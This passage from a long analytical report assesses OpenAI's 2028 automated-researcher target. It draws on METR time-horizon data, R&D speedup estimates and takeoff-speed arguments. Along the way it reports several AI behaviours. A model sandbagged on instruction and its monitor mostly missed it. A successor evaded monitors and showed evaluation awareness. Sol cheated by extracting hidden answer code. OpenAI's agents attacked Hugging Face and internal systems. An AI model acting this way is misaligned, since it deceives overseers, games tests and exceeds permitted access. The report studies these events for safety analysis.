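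- **Machine learning competitions.** These are 72 problems in which agents build and train models on real data.

In all five, someone other than the AI chose the goal and how to score the result. OpenAI described its capability test results as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might bring out more ability.

The tests could also understate ability if a model deliberately did badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they do not show that it held back on the self-improvement tests. The concern is more serious for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According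 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), that model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had also rated the earlier models below High. According to the critique of the framework, self-improvement was the only category without outside evaluators in GPT-5.5's card. Astra's card has the same gap, with outside tests of biological and cyber abilities but none in its section on self-improvement. METR had partly filled that gap for Sol with a June assessment, which concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research but relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

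### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

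P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI spends on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

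By October 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The horizon had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

Newer models are harder to place. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three very different results depending on how it treated those attempts:

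- Counting them as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It had warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on its set of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

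In November, METR published an updated plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that such abilities were also becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

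### An extrapolation to March 2028

Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasonable starting point because its horizon lies within the range METR considers reliable. METR published its first figure for the model on 20 February 2026, which is 770 days before 31 March 2028. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will be:

12 × 2^(770/129) ≈ 750 hours

That is more than four and a half months of full-time work. A three-month research project takes about 480 hours, which the trend would pass in January 2028, shortly before OpenAI's deadline. The calculation assumes that progress neither speeds up nor slows down, that a 50% success rate is good enough, and that research projects resemble METR's tasks.

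The last assumption is the weakest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most real work is messier. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer scores it.

OpenAI's own success rates allow the same calculation for real research tasks. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the rates for unaided work, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a horizon of 0.9 hours in March and about 2.4 hours in October. OpenAI's internal horizon therefore doubled about every 154 days.

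| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon on 31 March 2028 | Passes 480 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 104 days | 2,030 hours | August 2027 |
| METR, Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 129 days | 750 hours | January 2028 |
| METR, Opus 4.6, 12 hours | 158 days | 350 hours | June 2028 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, 2.4 hours | 129 days | 41 hours | July 2029 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, 2.4 hours | 154 days | 26 hours | January 2030 |

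The choice of tasks therefore matters more than the growth rate. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the horizon would have to double about every 70 days to reach three months by the deadline. Each estimate rests on two success rates and covers only work done without human help, whereas OpenAI's latest description of the researcher includes supervision. Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could also distort the estimates.

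Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap at a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He compared measurements from inside OpenAI and Google with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a general index of AI ability. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. This is a strong objection to using METR's trend to forecast what agents will do at work, but OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing exponentially on the figures above. If that continues, agents would reach three-month projects a year or two late.

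### How much AI has sped up research

METR has also tried to measure how AI affects the pace of research. The most detailed evidence is about Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

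METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the change, which growth in computing power did not explain. If the pace doubled, that share means AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is close to the 1.7 implied by OpenAI's survey of staff opinions, although the 1.8 is based on measured gains in models.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speedup. If Anthropic's pace doubled in the year to October 2026 and keeps doubling every year, it would reach five times its October 2025 pace in about February 2028. If the pace instead grew 1.4 times a year over the whole period, it would reach that level in 2030, and at 2.9 times a year it would do so in April 2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

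According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), readers cannot check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed on one point and called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer can fail to notice when its models cross its own threshold, which is a reason to want an outside opinion on OpenAI's High threshold too.

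An experiment avoids some of these difficulties by fixing the task and the human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times from changing the model alone. The pilot covers a single task with an easily measured goal, so it shows how quickly agents are becoming better engineering assistants but gives little evidence about whether they can choose a project.

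### Doing research and judging it

AI can already outperform experienced researchers when the goal is clear. At Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers, which is close to what OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped to build in 2023. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports that they reduced all ten and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

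The result shows that the agents did more than implement other people's ideas. But people had identified the failures and supplied ways to measure them, so each agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. Experiments on small models also take little compute. Aligning a much more capable system would involve failures that no one has yet identified, and a method that works on a small model might not work on a large one.

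Agents have done less well where people have already found most of the easy improvements. The Decoder described a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4% improvement, but the models made only small contributions. Two of the contest's most active contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

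Judgement matters so much because it reduces that waste. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month and 5% of its ideas are good. It will find five good ideas a month, even if agents write the code instantly. If somebody could recognise and discard half the bad ideas beforehand, 9.5% of the remaining ideas would be good, and the laboratory would find nine or ten a month with the same computing power. An intern can be useful without this skill because a supervisor chooses the experiments, but a researcher who lacks it will use the laboratory's resources on the wrong ones.

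TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), measures part of this ability. Models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, and the test compares their choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's lead over chance was little more than a third of the humans' lead. The evidence for even that lead is weak, since 60% is about 55 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Several models took the test, so the best score could easily be partly luck.

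Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. The experts' labels are an imperfect standard because people disagree about research and some proposals that look poor succeed, so a model with unusual but sound judgement would lose marks. Still, the newer models are much better at technical work, yet they do not agree with experts any more than older models did about which proposals are promising.

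METR's November tests found the same weakness in other tasks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of the reason is probably that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. OpenAI's finding that planning was only a tiny share of its agents' output fits this pattern.

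The weakness extends to ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI ability.

OpenAI could still meet its target in two ways. People could keep choosing the projects, which OpenAI's 2026 wording about human supervision seems to allow. Or agents could make up for poor judgement by trying far more ideas, as they can in mathematics. That would work less well for the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times.

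### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

Outside forecasters use different milestones, so their dates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a superhuman AI researcher appearing in September 2027. That system would be more capable than the one OpenAI is aiming for, and it would arrive six months before OpenAI's target date.

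In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic to be several months ahead of that scenario. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement (RSI) possibly less than a year away, meaning before November 2027. He added that it might not happen, because laboratories could stop, METR's estimates could be wrong, or research could run into a bottleneck nobody has yet seen.

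Naam disputes forecasts that AI will autonomously complete tasks worth years of human work by 2027. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, is more cautious about what the tests can establish. He was not surprised that models do poorly on open-ended tasks, and he wanted much more work on such tasks.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman AI researcher | September 2027 | None; it is a scenario |
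| Mowshowitz | Full RSI | Possibly before November 2027 | None; he calls the extrapolation "naive" |
| METR | Further acceleration at Anthropic, with no obvious bottleneck | Over the year from late 2026 | None |
| Naam | Autonomous completion of tasks that take people years | Later than 2027 | None |

Most of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks with clear answers will carry over to the rest of research. Mowshowitz's extrapolation holds only if it carries over almost completely. Naam's comparison suggests that it is carrying over slowly. A good test in 2027 would be whether models begin to clearly beat chance on TASTE, or design evaluations that METR's staff want to use. If they do, AI will be gaining the ability it most obviously lacks, and the early dates will become much more plausible.

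Prediction markets could estimate the probability that OpenAI will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but they would need a rule for settling bets. If a market accepted OpenAI's announcement, traders would partly be betting on how the company described its system. A market that used the Critical threshold would set a much higher bar and would need OpenAI's internal data on how long each model took to develop.

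## The argument that short timelines make gradual adaptation easier

In February 2023 OpenAI argued that an early start on advanced AI could help the world prepare, because it would probably lead to a slower takeoff. If so, a target such as March 2028 is compatible with OpenAI's policy of gradual release and may even support it. Otherwise, meeting the target would leave less time for the gradual adaptation that the policy is meant to allow.

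Altman had described the idea to the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023, using a two-by-two grid in which takeoff begins soon or late and then goes slowly or quickly. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he calls an early start with a slow takeoff "the safest world" and the one he thought was coming. OpenAI's February statement attributed the same preference to "many of us", so the preference may not have been unanimous. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, Altman gave rough figures for the grid, suggesting that takeoff might start the next year or in 20 years and last one year, five or ten. He was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*.

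### The premises

In a single sentence quoted in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (Lovely, 2024), OpenAI said that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and likely to bring a slower takeoff because of "less of a compute overhang". The fullest reconstruction of this argument from outside OpenAI is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI. Its two authors did not fully accept the argument, but they wanted critics to have a strong version to respond to.

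The argument begins with the claim that a slow takeoff is safer because it gives governments and companies time to notice a danger and agree on what to do about it. It is safer still if each system is only a little more capable than the last. Researchers can then use a model they already understand to help align the next one, and new abilities are less likely to suddenly exceed what existing safeguards can handle.

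The next premise is that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because it leaves less compute overhang. Compute overhang is computing power that exists but is not yet used for AI, and using it all at once would cause a jump in ability. Suppose the first AGI needs a million chips. If that is nearly all the suitable chips in the world, its developers must wait for new factories and power stations before they can build something much larger. If they discover the same method ten years later, when the world has 100 million chips, they can scale it up a hundredfold almost immediately.

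An early start may also mean that fewer developers have to coordinate. When the post appeared, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced AI. All of them were Western, and most acknowledged that it could be dangerous. Later there might be more companies, including Chinese ones, and the newcomers might be less cautious.

Finally, the argument holds only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Alignment researchers can experiment on very powerful systems only once those systems exist. Regulators often respond to problems they can see, and the public adapts to AI largely by using it.

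The post concedes that a late start would be better than an early one if takeoff were equally slow, since the world would have more time before it. The case for an early start therefore depends on the claim that waiting would make takeoff faster.

### A worked example

Suppose developers can follow one of two paths. On path A they press ahead, and takeoff starts in four years and lasts three. On path B they wait while unused computing power builds up, and takeoff starts in six years but lasts only one. If a year during takeoff is worth w years before it, the two paths score:

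A = 4 + 3w

B = 6 + w

Path A scores higher when w is greater than 1. Takeoff ends after seven years on both paths, so they differ only in how many of those years come before takeoff. But if waiting does not shorten takeoff, path B has six years before takeoff and three during it, so it scores 6 + 3w, two points more than path A for any value of w.

| Value of a takeoff year (w) | A: 4 years before, 3 during | B: 6 before, 1 during | B if waiting does not shorten takeoff: 6 before, 3 during |
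|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The example favors path A by assuming that each year of waiting shortens takeoff by a full year. If waiting two years shortened takeoff by only six months, path A would come out ahead only if w were above 4.

Nobody knows whether waiting would shorten takeoff. If waiting has a probability p of cutting takeoff from three years to one, and otherwise has no effect, path B's expected score is 6 + 3w − 2pw. Path A then scores higher only when w is greater than 1/p. If the probability is one in four, favoring path A requires believing that a year of takeoff is worth more than four earlier years.

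That could be true for alignment research. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that alignment researchers studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about today's AI (Alexander (2023), *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*). By the same reasoning, researchers may learn less from language models than from the far more dangerous systems that come later. But the researchers Alexander had spoken to already had enough to study in existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation arrived. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

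For the rest of society, w could be higher or lower. Altman told Loizos that OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost three years earlier, and that developers had had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT still astonished the public. People evidently do little to prepare for a technology they haven't noticed, which makes the years before takeoff less valuable. But training teachers or rebuilding a benefits system takes years no matter how visible AI becomes, and rules written during a takeoff may be out of date before they take effect.

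The same schedule can therefore help one group and hurt another. If a takeoff year is worth three earlier years to alignment researchers, path A wins 13 to 9 for them. If it is worth half an earlier year to a school system, path A loses 5.5 to 6.5 for the schools. OpenAI's policy is supposed to serve both developers who learn from releases and a society that needs time to adapt, so using a single value of w hides a conflict between these two aims.

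### Whether a developer can choose the speed of takeoff

OpenAI can make takeoff start earlier by working faster. It has much less power to slow takeoff down, because its speed depends on the technology and on what OpenAI's rivals do. Acting on the argument would therefore mean giving up time before takeoff in exchange for a slower takeoff that no company can guarantee.

Altman may have meant something more modest. He told Fridman that OpenAI tried to have "maximum impact" in a world with short timelines and a slow takeoff, and weighted its decisions accordingly. A company can sensibly plan for the situation in which it expects to be most useful, even if it can't bring that situation about. But Altman added that OpenAI was trying "to push for that kind of a world", which assumes it has some control over whether that world comes about.

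Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff will be slow in any case. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so we should expect someone to build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, and that system would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. This supports gradual release, because people would meet something close to AGI before AGI itself. It gives much less support for hurrying. If takeoff is slow because worse versions come first, it will still be slow after a delay, and path B will have its three years of takeoff too.

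OpenAI has warned that takeoff would probably go quickly in its final stages, which is a reason to expect short timelines to make gradual adaptation harder. The most likely cause of a fast takeoff is the automated AI research that the company hopes to achieve by March 2028.

A long takeoff helps people adapt less than its length suggests if most of that time comes at the beginning. Suppose takeoff has three steps, each of which would take human researchers a year. AI gives no help with the first, makes research three times as fast during the second, and ten times as fast during the third. The steps then take 12 months, four months and about five weeks. People would have a year to get used to the early systems but only five weeks for the most capable ones, where mistakes would matter most.

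Automation could also make takeoff equally fast whenever it begins. If takeoff always lasts a year, path A scores 4 + w and path B scores 6 + w, so waiting is better for every value of w.

In 2026, Altman said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," and called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* connected the remark to AI that OpenAI was already using internally to speed up its research. OpenAI had preferred short timelines combined with a slow takeoff. It has kept the short timelines, but Altman has become less confident of the slow takeoff that was supposed to make them safe.

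### OpenAI's chips and the compute overhang

A shortage of chips could still slow an automated takeoff. Automated AI researchers need computing power to run and more to test their ideas, so they cannot go much faster than the supply allows. This makes the overhang premise the best remaining support for starting early, but OpenAI has been trying to end the shortage.

In February 2024, a year after OpenAI's statement, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely doubted that he would raise that much, but said even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. A much larger supply of chips would bring AGI closer and make takeoff faster, without any gain in understanding. Lovely found this hard to reconcile with Altman's argument and invited him to explain if he had changed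 his mind. OpenAI's later plans have been smaller, but in August 2026 Altman called its computing programme probably the most expensive infrastructure project in history.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that chips create an overhang only if they sit unused. At the company's data centre site in Abilene, Texas, in September 2025, Altman said that everything OpenAI was building "still won't be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). If so, the new chips would be busy serving customers, not idle until AGI arrives. Steady construction could also let AI abilities rise steadily, whereas a shortage that ended suddenly might cause a jump.

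However, a company can move chips already in use to other work. If it uses 80% of its computing power for customers and 20% for research, moving half of the customers' share would triple its research computing without adding chips. Contracts and lost revenue would discourage this, but a company that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept the cost. The public would then have less access to AI just as the company's own systems were improving fastest, which is the opposite of what gradual release is meant to achieve.

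The overhang argument also complicates proposals to slow down. In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI suggested that advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models. If factories kept producing chips in the meantime, the limit would build up the kind of overhang OpenAI warned about in the same statement. Governments could avoid this by also limiting chip production, and developers could reduce it by lifting the limit in small steps. The argument is therefore stronger against a pause that ends abruptly than against slower progress in general.

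Better methods can have the same effect as more chips. Alexander described a version of the compute argument in which researchers should find the easy improvements now, so that a future AI cannot find them all at once and become far more capable on the same hardware. This argument supports doing a lot of research before takeoff, but it doesn't support an early takeoff. If AGI arrived early, more of those improvements might still be undiscovered, because people would have had less time to look for them.

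### Whether an early start leaves fewer rivals

The coordination premise has also become less plausible. In Alexander's example of the related "race argument", careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, so they can slow down for two years without losing the lead. Under this argument, they should go at full speed until the end and slow down then, when they could study the dangerous systems themselves.

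This works only if the lead lasts. Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and that small start-ups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E. In his view, racing ahead had "just moved everyone forward together".

OpenAI's releases may have attracted some of the competition. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), Mowshowitz described ChatGPT as a starting gun that massively increased interest and spending on AI. He also noted that the timing of r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had strongly affected people's decisions. A strategy that depends on few competitors is hard to combine with products that show everyone how valuable the technology is.

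Altman also wanted to avoid having too few competitors. He told Loizos that several AGIs would be better than one, because then no one would become too powerful, and that competition was good "at least until we get to AGI". A group of companies could satisfy both wishes if it was large enough to spread power but small enough to reach an agreement. However, the companies would have to stop competing around the time the rewards for winning were greatest.

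OpenAI's charter offers one mechanism for this. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it. A typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start, but asked who would decide that the odds had passed 50%, what counted as AGI and which projects qualified. He suggested that OpenAI publish firmer triggers in advance, since otherwise it could always conclude that they had not yet been met.

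### Continuous progress

In March 2025 OpenAI said it had come to believe in gradual release because it had moved from a "discontinuous" view of AGI, in which AGI arrives in a single sudden moment, to a "continuous" one. It wrote that experts who expected a sudden jump had seen the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress had seen it as a chance to learn.

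OpenAI had already written in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so it must have given up the discontinuous view between the launch of GPT-2 in 2019 and early 2023. The 2025 post therefore explained a policy that the company had followed for years.

Progress can be smooth and still too fast for society to adapt to. A legislature might spend two years on a law. If METR's trend continued for that long, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about fiftyfold without a sudden jump.

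*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes this objection at length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay explains that in AI forecasting, progress is continuous if new results fall where past data would have led people to expect them. It argues that being able to predict a dangerous situation does not make it manageable. It also points out that OpenAI expected a world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". The essay calls OpenAI's position "doublespeak" because compressing centuries of change into a few years is the opposite of gradual.

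The charge of doublespeak goes too far. OpenAI wrote that AGI's transformative impact would start within a few years, but did not say when the change would be complete. The transformation could begin in 2028 and take decades. But the central objection is still valid, because OpenAI inferred from "continuous" that "society has time to adapt" without saying how fast it expected progress to be.

Mowshowitz agreed with releasing models iteratively under the conditions of 2025, but thought OpenAI was far too confident that there would be no abrupt changes. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible past examples of such changes. He worried more that safety methods might stop working just as AI became capable enough to make the failure dangerous, since greater capability could cause both.

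He also argued that removing the last person from a process could matter far more than removing the others. By Amdahl's law, research can be at most ten times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, but up to 100 times as fast at 99%. At 100%, people would no longer limit the pace, though chips and experiments still would. AI's share of the work could therefore rise smoothly while the pace of research changed abruptly near the end. Experience of working with AI at 90% might then be a poor guide to working with it at 99%.

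Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought iterative deployment worked best when a company released models very often, with only minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI worked this way, since some of its new systems might differ significantly from earlier ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). If OpenAI wants small steps between public releases, it also has to keep its internal models from getting far ahead of its public ones.

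### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of the discontinuous view was its own caution over GPT-2. In February 2019 the company announced the model and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version and the full one some months after that, and no great harm followed.

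Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. He praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the release had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI put the model out in stages and shared what it had learned at each one. He said no part of this had depended on a discontinuous view of AGI.

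The sequence of releases supports Brundage. OpenAI put out a partial model, watched what happened and then put out the rest, which is what it now recommends. His memory doesn't establish what everyone else at the company was thinking, and some colleagues may well have seen GPT-2 as a rehearsal for something more dangerous. But worry about misuse of a new kind of model was reason enough to stage the release.

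The argument affects how much evidence of danger OpenAI should need before it delays a release. Brundage feared that the post set up a burden of proof in which concerns were alarmist, and the company would "just keep shipping", unless people had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The MIRI essay went further and argued that a company building a system it does not know how to control should have to show that the system is safe.

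The harmless outcome does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to be careful. If the chance of serious misuse in 2019 was 5%, a delay of some months would have been worthwhile, even though it would look unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Mowshowitz made the related point that nobody could have recalled the full model if OpenAI had immediately let anyone download it, as critics in 2019 wanted. Releasing it in stages let the company test whether it was harmless while it could still stop the release.

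### What a gradual release would require

Alexander thought that OpenAI's pace did not fit its argument. He wrote that a company that wanted people to adapt to each system would release one AI, then wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. OpenAI instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. He concluded that the company was gradual only in the sense that it did not do all its research in secret and release the results at once.

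His standard is too strict to use as a rule. Societies are still adapting to the internet, and a developer that waited for them to finish might never release anything again. Nor would one company's waiting stop its competitors. As the LessWrong post argues, if one company holds a model back and a rival releases something similar a year later, the public sees a larger jump than if the first company had released its model. OpenAI can fairly reply that frequent releases are the best a single company can do while its competitors keep working.

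That is a reason to release models that already exist, but it does not show that OpenAI should build the next one as quickly as possible. Alexander called the drawback of speed "burning timeline". The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut the time available to alignment researchers from 20 years to eight. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. On this view, a harmless chatbot can still do damage if its success brings the dangerous systems closer.

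He also considered what he called the fire alarm argument, that at some point an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments and companies act together. It would be better for that to happen five years before AI becomes extremely dangerous than five months before, and moving fast now might lengthen the interval. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which may be the closest thing to such an alarm so far. The attack came 20 months before OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, an interval closer to five months than to five years.

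All these arguments depend on people behaving well later. The companies that are moving fast now would have to use their lead for safety when the most profitable products came within reach, and governments would have to respond sensibly to the first serious incident. If a takeoff year used well is worth three earlier years, but the chance that people use it well is only one in four, its expected value is 0.75 earlier years, and path A is the worse choice. Pachocki's call for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI's chief scientist wants to carry out the companies' part of the plan, but he cannot do so for other companies.

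Mowshowitz offered the most usable standard: he thought iterative deployment could be a great policy only if developers used it partly to "figure out when to stop". Before each release, a company could state what it expected to happen and which results would make it delay the next model. It could be bolder with models it keeps on its own servers, which it can withdraw if something goes wrong, than with models anyone can download.

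### Slow adoption as a defence

OpenAI's best practical defence is that releasing its models has worked. In August 2026, Altman argued that by shipping to real users the company had made more progress on safety than critics expected, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He made a similar argument to Fridman in 2023, saying that many early predictions about AI safety had turned out to be wrong and that he knew of no way to solve such a problem except by "iterating our way through it". But he does not expect this to get easier. In August he thought the smartest models were about as smart as the smartest people and would soon overtake them, and said that OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development.

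Altman has also found that the economy changes more slowly than he expected. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought businesses would face rapid disruption, but people kept buying from the same companies. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, and he was grateful because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". This and his remark about a faster takeoff can both be true, since AI can improve very quickly inside a laboratory while most offices keep working as before.

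Inertia gives workers and employers more time, but it does not protect against dangers that do not depend on wide adoption, such as a criminal using a new model to attack computer systems or an AI escaping its developers' control. It also weakens the other half of OpenAI's case, because people learn about AI by using it, and those who keep working in their old ways get little practice. Altman admitted that he still pastes text between messaging apps and reads his own email, although his company makes an agent that could do much of this.

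## What OpenAI released, withheld and paused in 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt. The company slowed down twice in 2026, but both times to secure its own systems. Neither pause changed its target dates. OpenAI declared its AI research intern finished on schedule in September, and it kept March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher.

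### Two pauses and a release

The first slowdown followed the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by attempting tasks and earning rewards for success. OpenAI made the slowdown public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It described the pause in the past tense, though ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described it as still to come.

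On 7 August, OpenAI placed further limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments and began monitoring all of its work with tools. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment.

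| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a training service, restored it with restrictions, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Added limits on Astra |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 6 September | Declared the research intern target met and repeated the March 2028 date |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access |
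| 5 November | Released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work |
| 18 November | Published safety rules for each stage from training to release |

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". No law required the company to hold back its largest training run. According to ABC News, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

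The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than 3% of the 29 months between the announcement of the March 2028 target and its deadline. They did not stop all research, since some work resumed under stronger controls.

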